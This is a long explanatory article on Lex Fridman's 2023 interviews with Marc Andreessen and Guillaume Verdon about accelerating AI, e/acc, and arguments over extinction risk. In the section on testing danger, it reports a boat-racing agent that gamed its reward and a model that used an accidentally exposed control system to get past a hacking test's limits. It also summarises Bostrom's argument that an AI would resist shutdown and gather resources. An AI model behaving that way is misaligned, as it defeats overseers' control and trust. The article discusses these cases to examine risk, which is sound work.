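# Lex Fridman's interviews with Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon on accelerating AI

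## The podcast, the two guests and the AI debate of 2023

In 2023 the American podcaster Lex Fridman published long interviews with two accelerationists, which here means people who want AI to advance faster and with few legal limits. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, appeared in June in episode 386. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, appeared on 29 December in episode 407. That year, many leading AI researchers warned publicly that the technology might cause human extinction, and both men used part of their interviews to answer those warnings.

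### The host

Fridman trained as a computer scientist and received his doctorate from Drexel University in 2014 for work on recognising computer users by their behaviour. A year later he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study drivers. He made his name with a 2019 paper reporting that people using Tesla's semi-autonomous driving system stayed attentive, which went against most earlier research on how people handle automation. Elon Musk praised the work and gave Fridman an interview at Tesla, after which the podcast's audience grew sharply. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road-safety regulator, called the study "deeply flawed", and it later disappeared from MIT's website. Fridman has been a research scientist at another MIT laboratory since 2022.

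Fridman started the show in 2018 as *The Artificial Intelligence Podcast* and renamed it after himself in 2020. By then it covered subjects well beyond AI, and its guests now include scientists, athletes, artists and heads of government. He usually talks with one guest for about three hours. The podcast had 3.6 million subscribers in early 2024. Its YouTube channel now has 4.88 million, and its videos have about 855 million views.

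People disagree about the value of this format. Manolis Kellis, an MIT professor, describes Fridman as a listener who pushes no agenda. The journalist Elizabeth Lopatto called him a "softball interviewer", and the reporter Ellen Huet wrote that technology executives see the show as a friendlier alternative to adversarial press interviews.

### The guests and their stakes in AI

Andreessen studied computer science at the University of Illinois, where in 1993 he helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He then founded Netscape, which sold the first commercial browser, and in 2009 he co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm invests in AI companies, holds a lot of cryptocurrency, and put $400 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter. Andreessen also writes essays that the technology industry reads closely. "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) is the best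 known, and "Why AI Will Save the World" came out in the same month as his interview with Fridman. By late 2023 he had soured on the Biden administration, partly over its antitrust enforcement and its push to regulate cryptocurrency.

Verdon came to AI from physics. He grew up in Canada, studied at McGill University and the University of Waterloo, and worked on quantum machine learning, the use of computers that exploit quantum effects to run learning algorithms. He contributed to TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for the field, and worked at X, the company's secretive research laboratory. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he recalls quitting, moving back in with his parents, selling his car and spending about $100,000 on graphics processors.

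In 2022 Verdon co-founded Extropic, which designs chips for generative AI. Its chips use bits that fluctuate randomly between 0 and 1, with probabilities the designer can set, rather than the stable bits of an ordinary chip. The company announced $14.1 million in early funding in December 2023, the month of the interview.

Both men therefore gain if AI spreads quickly and governments leave it alone, Andreessen through his firm's holdings and Verdon through demand for computing hardware. This matters when judging their frequent charge that other people's positions on AI safety serve a commercial interest, though it is no reason to dismiss their arguments.

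### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is the movement that links the two guests. Its followers see rapid technological growth as the best moral course. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023), a news report on the Verdon episode, describes a stronger version of this view, in which pursuing progress almost regardless of the consequences is the only ethically justifiable course.

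Several founders of effective accelerationism described its origins in early 2023 in a Twitter Space, a live audio chat. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a loose, unofficial transcript of that conversation. Verdon and a pseudonymous friend, bayeslord, had been talking in such chats at three or four in the morning, with perhaps five to twenty people listening. They found that they both disliked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation and that funds much of the work on AI risk. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Verdon said. Another member of the group suggested the name. Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022, and several users replied by asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

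Bayeslord also had a more serious worry. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could wreck civilisation by default. Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance as measures that might be needed to prevent this. Bayeslord, admittedly paraphrasing, took this as a recommendation. In early 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to effective altruist causes, was gaining political influence, and bayeslord began to think that somebody might build such a system. The transcript quotes bayeslord as saying, "I just don't want to live in a panopticon."

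In July 2022, the two friends set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a list of bullet points that runs from the physics of how life arose to free markets. They hold that competition among many different actors finds useful things better than central control does, so heavy regulation slows progress by reducing the variety of what people try. They present this view in opposition to what they call the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. They also state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and they expect that if minds are to spread to the stars, those minds will run on something non-biological.

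The movement's practical aims appear in a separate post, which Fridman read aloud during the interview. There are four:

1. Harness more energy, which in the short term "almost certainly means nuclear fission".
2. Increase human flourishing through policies that favour population growth and economic growth.
3. Create AGI, which the post calls "the single greatest force multiplier in human history".
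4. Develop transport between planets and eventually between stars.

The first aim is based on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as reaches its planet in sunlight, a Type II as much as its star produces, and a Type III as much as its galaxy produces. AGI matters so much to the movement because members expect AGI to speed up everything else on the list.

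Followers of e/acc call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers", a disparaging word for people who think AI may cause human extinction. Effective altruists who work on AI risk fear that an AGI with the wrong goals could end humanity, and they want developers to be careful. E/acc's followers mostly think this danger is negligible, and add that competing firms would handle it better than a regulator could.

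E/acc and effective altruism are closer on the long-run future than either side likes to admit. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a critic of both, suggests that on a map of ideologies five feet across, the two would sit about an inch apart. Both would be some three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the treatment of workers. Torres seems right about their long-run goals, since both movements hope for a vast civilisation spread through space. But in 2023 they disagreed sharply about how fast to develop AI and who should have the power to slow it down.

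### Andreessen's endorsement

Andreessen took part in the same Twitter Space, some months before his interview with Fridman. He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" but was unsure whether he counted as a full member, so he described his view and asked. He said that most accelerationists on the left or right want to speed things up to break them. He wanted more growth because he saw it as good in itself, and because he thought politics turns into a fight over fixed resources without it. He thought the trouble since the 1970s had been too little change. Verdon replied, "Nailed it." The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) noted that by September Andreessen had added "e/acc" to his profile on X, the renamed Twitter. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had done the same.

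On 16 October 2023, Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", about 5,200 words on his firm's website. He argues that growth keeps a society healthy and that technology is the only dependable source of growth. He also claims that markets discover what people need better than any planner can, and that cheap intelligence combined with cheap energy will bring abundance. He considers slowing AI down a way of killing people, because people will die whom AI would have saved. The essay lists "sustainability" among its enemies and ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", including Friedrich Nietzsche and Beff Jezos, who was still pseudonymous at the time.

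The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of the roughly 108 statements in Andreessen's manifesto, but objected to acceleration where AI might threaten human existence. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe" and compared the text to a creed. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen that February, published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

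The manifesto also shows where the two guests differ. "The techno-capital machine works for us," Andreessen writes, in a line quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). By "techno-capital machine" he means technology and markets feeding each other's growth, and by "us" he means human beings. Verdon uses the same phrase, but in the *Notes* he and bayeslord follow what they call the "will of the universe", and the beneficiary is intelligence in any form.

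### The events of 2023

The two men joined a debate that had been building since the spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the laboratories carried on with their work.

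In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a much shorter text, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as Axios recalled the next year. His signature made the statement hard to dismiss as the fear of outsiders, but it also let accelerationists ask why the head of a leading AI company would want governments to worry about AI. Their answer was often regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen recorded his interview with Fridman within weeks of the statement.

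The warnings also spread the slang term p(doom), which means a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills all or most humans. Fridman asked Verdon about his p(doom) in December.

In the autumn Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others published a paper on managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress. Bengio and Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. Fridman read four of the paper's proposals to Verdon:

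- independent auditors should have access to AI laboratories;
- governments and companies should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety;
- companies should have to adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models;
- technology companies should be liable for harms from their AI that they could have foreseen and prevented.

These are far milder than a pause, and they gave Verdon something concrete to accept or refuse.

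OpenAI then nearly collapsed. Its board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, and by the following Tuesday he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The Free Press described the dispute as a battle between effective altruism and e/acc for the soul of Silicon Valley, and Verdon read it much the same way. *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, a CNBC article carried by NBC Chicago, more cautiously named the fear of AI getting out of control as one prominent tension. That account fits better, because the board said it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Altman had also signed the extinction statement six months earlier, which makes him an unlikely champion for e/acc.

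### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified Verdon as the man behind the Beff Jezos account. The University of Colorado Denver's National Center for Media Forensics had compared recordings of the two voices and supported the match. Verdon said the reporters also went through company filings and his private Facebook page, and contacted his investors, who then warned him. He confirmed the story himself because, he told Fridman, "they had me cornered". He also had to reveal more about Extropic than he had planned.

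Forbes said the decision was in the public interest. Verdon thought this a poor excuse for what he called doxxing, publishing someone's private information against their wishes. His account had just reached 50,000 followers, and he asked where the line was. He had wanted readers to judge his ideas apart from his job and credentials. He said he ran the account partly to accuse the big AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, and that they would now know "where to apply pressure to silence me". Pirate Wires' *Thot Police*, an angry opinion piece, took his side and stressed how little power he had, with only an early-stage start-up and a Twitter following.

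The claim about power is the weak part of this defence, and Verdon himself weakened it further when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that many executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their moves. Six weeks before the article, one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley had listed Beff Jezos as a patron saint. The account was also attacking the largest AI companies while its owner was secretly building an AI hardware company. Verdon attributed that secrecy to habits he had learned at Google's X. None of this refutes his general point that people speak and even think more freely without their names attached, and Fridman had some sympathy with it. But Fridman also asked what would happen once one person could run an army of convincing anonymous bots. Verdon answered that platforms should certify which accounts are human and let the humans keep their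 pseudonyms.

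## Marc Andreessen's case against fear of AI, June 2023

Andreessen (2023) first made his case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words that he published on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, Fortune). Thompson generally agrees with him about AI but tried to push back in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*.

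Fridman's interview came out on 22 June. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's outline, about 75 minutes of the three-hour conversation covered the essay's subjects. Of those, 30 minutes were on the dangers of AI and four were on China, which Andreessen considers the greatest danger of all.

### More intelligence for everyone

Andreessen begins with research on human intelligence, which he says shows that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, including school, work, income, health, settling conflicts and raising children. He adds that people used their intelligence to build everything that separates modern life from subsistence farming. He concludes that if AI gives everyone more intelligence to draw on, all of these outcomes should improve. Every child would have an endlessly patient tutor, every scientist would have a collaborator, and generals would have advisers who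 help them avoid needless deaths.

Andreessen put this in terms of IQ when he spoke with Fridman. According to TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he promised everyone an assistant with an IQ of 140 or more, followed by assistants at or above Einstein's level, which he put at 160. Fox Business' *Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen* reported the idea as AI raising a person's own IQ.

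The research, though, compares people who differ in their own intelligence, so it is weak evidence about what happens when everyone gets the same clever assistant. Some of clever people's advantage in jobs and income comes from outperforming others, which not everyone can do at once. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, objects that its list of things intelligence has built leaves out weapons. Jacobs also doubts that better advice would make wars less bloody, since governments at war often want to kill a lot of people. Andreessen's argument is much stronger for medicine and science, where the main obstacle is often that nobody knows the answer.

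### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen thinks the fear of AI is a moral panic like the ones over electric light, cars and radio. He explains the push for regulation with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described how "bootleggers and Baptists" end up supporting the same law. Andreessen's example is Prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely believed it was ruining society, and bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally.

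The Baptists of AI are the people who believe it may kill everyone. Andreessen says of them, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win. His example is banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks are now much larger.

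This is a sensible warning about how AI laws could go wrong. But Andreessen then extends it to anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI, calling such a person "probably a Bootlegger". A licensing law does not give a think-tank researcher a protected market. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. If a financial interest counts against someone, Andreessen's own investments would count against him too. He does concede that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer.

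### Why he thinks AI will not kill everyone

Andreessen mainly argues that the fear rests on a category error. He says AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to fight for survival. In his view, it is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals of its own and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Jordan Harbinger, another podcaster, also interviewed him about why he thinks even AGI will not become autonomous.

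Several readers who like AI found this too quick. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a blog post from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, complains that Andreessen psychoanalyses worried people and says almost nothing about the danger itself. *Why AI may not save the world*, by a private-equity investor who is hugely optimistic about AI, calls his dismissals of major risks superficial. In a debate with Andreessen, summarised by Summify, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris argued that a very competent system could be dangerous without malice.

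AI safety researchers had been making Harris's point for years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which came up in the episode, Bostrom argues that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both help it reach the goal. The system does not need to be alive or hate anyone to do this, just as a chess program does not need to be alive to take its opponent's queen.

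Jacobs noticed that Andreessen's description of AI changes to suit the argument. He calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate", but describes the AI that might kill people as only code. Andreessen could reply that a program can act compassionately without feeling anything. That is true, but then a program can also pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

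Andreessen then compares people who fear AI to an apocalyptic cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserts AI into it in brackets. In his version, believers think that only dramatic events, such as AI bans or airstrikes on data centres, can save the world. The airstrikes refer to a March 2023 article in Time magazine in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Jacobs, who does not expect AI to kill everyone, points out that Yudkowsky is far from typical, and the May statement did not call for airstrikes.

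The many failed predictions of the end of the world are a fair reason to be sceptical at first, but they do not show that these people are wrong. The definition also fits Andreessen rather well, since he hopes AI will help cure all diseases and says that replacing all human labour would mean "a straight spiral up to a material utopia".

In the interview he added three more practical objections, which TwinMind lists briefly. He called the shift from "AI" to "AGI" a sleight of hand. His complaint is understandable, because people can test a real chatbot but can attribute any power to an imaginary AGI. But several companies were openly trying to build AGI in 2023, so it is reasonable to ask what would happen if they succeeded.

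He also asked where an evil AGI would get its chips. Advanced AI runs on specialised processors that are expensive, scarce and use a lot of electricity, and he thought these physical limits would hold it back. They probably would slow down a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI too quick for anyone to respond. They would help less if the AI was already running on its developer's chips, or could break into someone else's. The objection is also hard to reconcile with his argument about regulation, that nobody can control AI because it is made of "the easiest material in the world to come by", mathematics and code. If a rogue AI would struggle to get enough chips, governments could regulate AI by regulating chips.

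His last objection was that chatbots already reason about moral questions with some subtlety. This is decent evidence against the old fear that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand what people value. But people who reason well about ethics sometimes behave badly, and the same could be true of AI.

### Whether the danger is testable

Andreessen objects that the fear of AI causing human extinction is unscientific. In the essay, he asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asks what would prove the idea wrong and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. He says people usually reply that he can't prove extinction won't happen.

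Fridman suggested that finding a physical limit on how far intelligence can grow could disprove the danger. This would work in principle, but only if the limit were fairly close to human intelligence, because a far higher one would still allow a dangerous machine. Nobody has found a limit that close to the human level.

A better approach is to break the fear into parts. For AI to cause extinction by escaping human control, it would have to do things its developers did not want, get past their safeguards, and become powerful enough that nobody could stop it. Researchers can already look for the first two. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an AI that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Its developers wanted it to finish the race, but it never did. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and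 scored more than human players usually did.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports a mild case of a model getting past its intended limits. In a hacking test, the program that the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless in itself. Tests like these partly answer the question about danger zones, because developers can watch for such behaviour as models improve. They could also be evidence against the fear if more capable models stopped behaving this way.

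Neither case is enough to calculate a probability of extinction, because nobody knows how often such misbehaviour would grow into an attempt to take control, or how often such an attempt would succeed. In the hacking test, OpenAI's staff noticed what the model had done. That could mean that safeguards work or that they are starting to fail, and one case is not enough to tell which. Human extinction has also never happened, so there is no past rate to calculate from. Any p(doom) is therefore partly a guess, and Verdon refused to give one when Fridman asked in December. Nobody can test the final number, as Andreessen says, but he is wrong to treat the whole worry as untestable.

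### Von Neumann and the atomic spies

Many of the people warning about AI had helped invent it, which gave their warnings weight. Andreessen replied that scientists are bad judges of how people should use their inventions, and he cited the atomic bomb as evidence.

In the essay he quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later agonised over it: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen suspects that AI researchers who voice regret are doing the same, and he tells readers to watch what those researchers build.

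Andreessen went further in his interview with Fridman. Lex Clips' *John von Neumann wanted to start World War III* (2023), a six-minute extract, covers two cases. The first is the spies who gave the Soviet Union the secrets of the bomb, partly because they thought it unsafe for one country to have it alone. Andreessen called this a horrific mistake that may have kept the Iron Curtain in place for 50 more years. The second is von Neumann, who was sure there would be a third world war, which never came, and wanted the United States to strike the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Andreessen said such people misjudge these questions because they spend their lives in laboratories and know little history, theology or ethics.

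Fridman wondered whether it would have been safe for the United States to be the only nuclear power. Andreessen replied that the spies had justified themselves with the same argument. Fridman then asked who should make such decisions, and suggested that technology companies' ethics departments can be as arrogant as the scientists. Andreessen agreed that both were bad choices and said elected leaders should have some role.

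Andreessen believes nuclear weapons prevented a third world war because each side could destroy the other. But that balance required a Soviet bomb, which the spies helped the Soviet Union get sooner. He admitted that he was guessing about what might have happened. Still, it is odd that he relies on untestable claims about the Cold War after rejecting the fear of AI as untestable.

The two cases show that brilliant scientists can be terrible at politics. But whether a company can keep control of its AI is largely a technical question, and the people who build AI know more about that than most. If scientists should not decide how society uses AI, the obvious alternative is elected governments, but Andreessen wants governments to leave AI companies mostly alone.

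### Harmful speech and criminal use

Andreessen expects the fear of harmful AI speech to lead to censorship. He watched social media companies come under pressure to remove hate speech and misinformation, and he thinks the same activists have moved on to AI. He accepts that some material, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, should be off limits. But he worries about what follows once a system for restricting speech exists, saying that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." He argues that the stakes are higher with AI because it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world."

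According to TwinMind, Andreessen preferred filters that run on the user's own device to filters that a company applies to everyone. He also liked Community Notes, which adds a correction to a Twitter post only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

His concern about a few companies deciding what billions of people can read is a good one, even for someone who worries about extinction. But he is wrong to say that the word "alignment" came from people worried about social harms. Researchers worried about dangerous AI were already using it in the mid-2010s to mean getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Some of what he attacks as speech policing is therefore work on keeping AI under control.

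Criminal use is the only risk on his list that Andreessen fully accepts as real. He says that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, so the police can enforce existing laws. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence. In the essay he suggests digital signatures that prove a video is real, and in the interview he mentions vaccines that work against many viruses at once. He thinks stopping the spread of AI altogether would require a world government that watched every computer.

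This works well for fraud and fake videos, where the damage is usually limited and the police can act afterwards. It is much less reassuring for a bioweapon, because punishing the attacker would not undo the deaths, and vaccines take time to make and distribute. Andreessen assumes that defenders will gain at least as much from AI as attackers. That may be true for some threats and false for others, and he does not go through them. There are also many possible laws between doing nothing and monitoring every computer, such as requiring companies to test their strongest models before release.

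### Jobs and inequality

Andreessen argues that the fear of AI taking jobs rests on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that machines make production cheaper, so prices fall and people spend the savings on other things, which creates new industries and jobs. Workers who use the machines also produce more, he says, so employers compete for them and wages rise. He points out that fears of mass unemployment came and went in the 2000s and 2010s, and that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

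He then takes the extreme case, in which machines replace all existing human work. He argues that prices would fall almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to meet it. The argument is weakest here, because if AI could also do the new jobs more cheaply, it is not clear why anyone would hire people at a good wage. Low prices also don't help people much if they have no income. AI that could do everything would differ from past machines, which replaced some human skills and left others valuable.

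*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among American 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew, so the study shows neither mass unemployment nor the record job growth that Andreessen thought AI might bring.

He also denies that AI will make its owners rich at everyone else's expense. He argues that a company earns the most by selling to as many people as possible, citing Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the money to develop cheaper ones. In 2023 people could already use Microsoft's and Google's chatbots for free. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention keeps new technology out.

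This argument is strong on who gets to use AI but weaker on who gets the income. Everyone could have a superb free assistant while most of the profits went to AI companies' shareholders, and people who had lost their jobs to AI would still need money for rent.

### China

Andreessen ends the essay with what he calls the greatest risk, that China will lead the world in AI instead of the United States and its allies. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and plans to spread that system abroad through 5G networks, loans and apps such as TikTok. His answer is Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War: "We win, they lose." According to TwinMind, he estimated in the interview that China was about a year behind and worried that regulation would make the United States lose its lead.

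The fear of AI-powered authoritarianism is reasonable, but Andreessen's plan includes no restrictions at all on open-source AI, which Chinese companies can download as easily as anyone else. He knew that China was already using published American research. By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were only some months behind the strongest American ones. A race also does nothing to solve the problem of control, which the winner would face as much as the loser if Bostrom is right about how AI could go wrong.

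### His later views and political spending

Andreessen returned to the podcast in January 2025 for episode 458. The full title of Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen* lists Trump and power before AI. Fridman began by asking what the best possible next year or two would look like for large and small technology companies.

Andreessen has remained optimistic about AI. In May 2026, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed AI as something that mostly adds to people's abilities. A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, Malice and Andreessen (2026) returned to the idea that people fear technology because they misunderstand innovation. Andreessen has also become more specific about work. In another interview, summarized in Video Highlight's *Marc Andreessen*, he tells people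 to think about losing tasks rather than whole jobs.

Andreessen has changed his mind more about speed. In 2023 he expected AI to accelerate very quickly if governments allowed it. In its introduction to *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), his firm, a16z, says he thinks change will come more slowly than both utopians and doomers expect, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it.

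He has also changed how he talks about AGI. By May 2026 he was telling interviewers that AGI had arrived about three months earlier, according to a profile published alongside the Lex Clips extract. If he thinks AGI exists, he can no longer dismiss it as a sleight of hand. He could instead argue that it arrived without killing anyone, though a few months is a short time to judge by.

In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The network supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that the heads of big AI companies might use regulation to shut out start-ups, but his firm was now funding a campaign against regulation alongside OpenAI's president. In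 November 2025 the network chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill.

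## Guillaume Verdon's case for acceleration, December 2023

Verdon starts from physics, whereas Andreessen argued mainly from economics and history. Verdon believes the laws of physics favour a civilisation that keeps growing. His nearly three-hour interview came out four weeks after Forbes published his name.

### The physics of growth

At 10:23 in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Verdon describes life as a fire that seeks out free energy, which is energy that can do useful work, such as that in sunlight and food. Living things use this energy to sustain themselves and give it off as heat, which Verdon says people do far better than a rock of the same mass. He adds that matter is "exponentially more likely" to follow paths that capture more free energy and give off more heat. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* treats evolution, intelligence and capitalism as later stages of the same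 process. Verdon concludes that civilisation tends to grow and that people should help it grow.

He took the idea from Jeremy England, then a physicist at MIT. Under England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, matter driven by an energy source, such as life on Earth driven by the Sun, tends towards forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which a journal published in 2013, worked out how much heat a living thing must give off when it copies itself. His inequality can be written like this:

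Q/T + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p)

Q is the average heat released, T is the temperature in units of energy, ΔS is the change in entropy (roughly, disorder) inside the system, and p is the probability that the change would run backwards in the same amount of time. For a dividing bacterium, that would mean one of the two cells turning back into the food it came from. This is extremely unlikely, so 1/p is very large and the bacterium has to produce a lot of entropy, mostly by giving off heat. England estimated that *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum.

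The inequality sets a minimum amount of heat that a system must give off to make a change that is hard to undo. Giving off more heat does not in itself make a change more likely. An electric heater, for example, gives off plenty of heat but does not become more like a living thing.

The mathematical physicist Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's relation another way and thought it rested on serious physics. But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, showed that the relation places almost no limit on how fast real organisms grow and die. Bacteria do not die by turning back into food. With their actual death rate, the inequality requires only 7.6 units of entropy per division, while England estimated that a bacterium produces about 330 billion.

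Verdon's word "exponentially" comes from a later paper, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. They compare two possible outcomes, A and B, for a system that something outside is driving. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(odds of A over B) = disorder + reversibility + heat − unevenness

Each term is the difference between A and B. Heat is the amount the system gives off on the way to the outcome, and unevenness is how much that amount varies from one run to the next. Reversibility counts in A's favour because an outcome that easily turns back into the starting state is usually easy to reach too. If A and B differ only in heat, five extra units for A make it about 150 times as likely as B.

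That "only" matters a lot because the other three terms can outweigh the heat. Perunov and colleagues state explicitly that they do not predict a system will end up wherever it dissipates the most on average.

Physicists still disagree about how far the idea goes. The 2019 review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* is fairly favourable and accepts that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". It points out that a path can be more likely than its reverse without being more likely than a different path. It also describes a simulation by England and two colleagues in which a toy chemical system became worse at absorbing energy. England wrote in 2015 that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than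 a resonantly vibrating goblet". *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls the idea a hypothesis.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but rejects e/acc's use of it. Mercury takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as Earth but has no life. The theory also requires an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known one. If the aim were to produce entropy, throwing everything into a black hole would produce more than any civilisation could.

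England's work may help explain how some simple systems organise themselves, but it gives no reason to expect that a society that develops AI faster is more likely to last.

### From "tends to grow" to "ought to grow"

Fridman was wary of reducing human experience to an equation (2:30:42). Verdon replied that his claim was only statistical and that people were not on "stiff rails". He then compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey even if they don't believe in it, and said thermodynamics is there "whether we like it or not" (2:31:12).

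That is true, but a society that slowed AI down would obey thermodynamics just as well as one that sped it up. If growth were unavoidable, it would not need a movement to promote it. If people have a choice, they need a reason to choose growth, and a tendency for something to happen is not a reason to want it. For example, many children used to die young, and people were right to fight that tendency.

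Verdon makes a better argument earlier in the interview (49:37). He says consciousness is precious and people should spread it to preserve it, because "the options are to grow or die". This argument starts from something people value, but it supports faster AI only if faster AI would preserve consciousness, and people worried about extinction doubt that it would.

The *Notes* tries to settle this by saying that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. That claim is a guess, because England's equations contain no term for consciousness. Verdon also told Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information grows the most (53:10). If so, that arrangement might not include people.

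### Energy as a measure of progress

Verdon thinks effective altruists are wrong to measure pleasure and suffering. He says adding these up could lead them to focus on the pain of farmed shrimp or to approve of people scrolling TikTok forever (2:29:04). He would instead measure progress by energy, which he calls objective and hard to game (2:29:54).

The usual formula for the Kardashev scale is K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts, which gives a K of about 0.73. Reaching 1 would require 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much, which would take a little over 300 years at 2 percent annual growth. Verdon's Type I, based on sunlight (1:45:43), would require more than 8,000 times current use.

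Poor countries need more energy, but energy use is a flawed measure of progress because it can rise without benefiting anyone. A country could raise its score by heating empty buildings, and it would lower its score by switching to LED bulbs that give the same light. Verdon's company, Extropic, wants to run AI on much less energy. Its success would also lower the score, unless people used the saved energy to run more AI.

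### Whether the market will make AI safe

Verdon denies that e/acc is reckless. He thinks whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does (36:57). He argues that businesses liable for their products will not want to build them on unreliable AI, so AI companies will compete to make it reliable. He trusts this process more than regulation, which he expects big companies to write for their own benefit.

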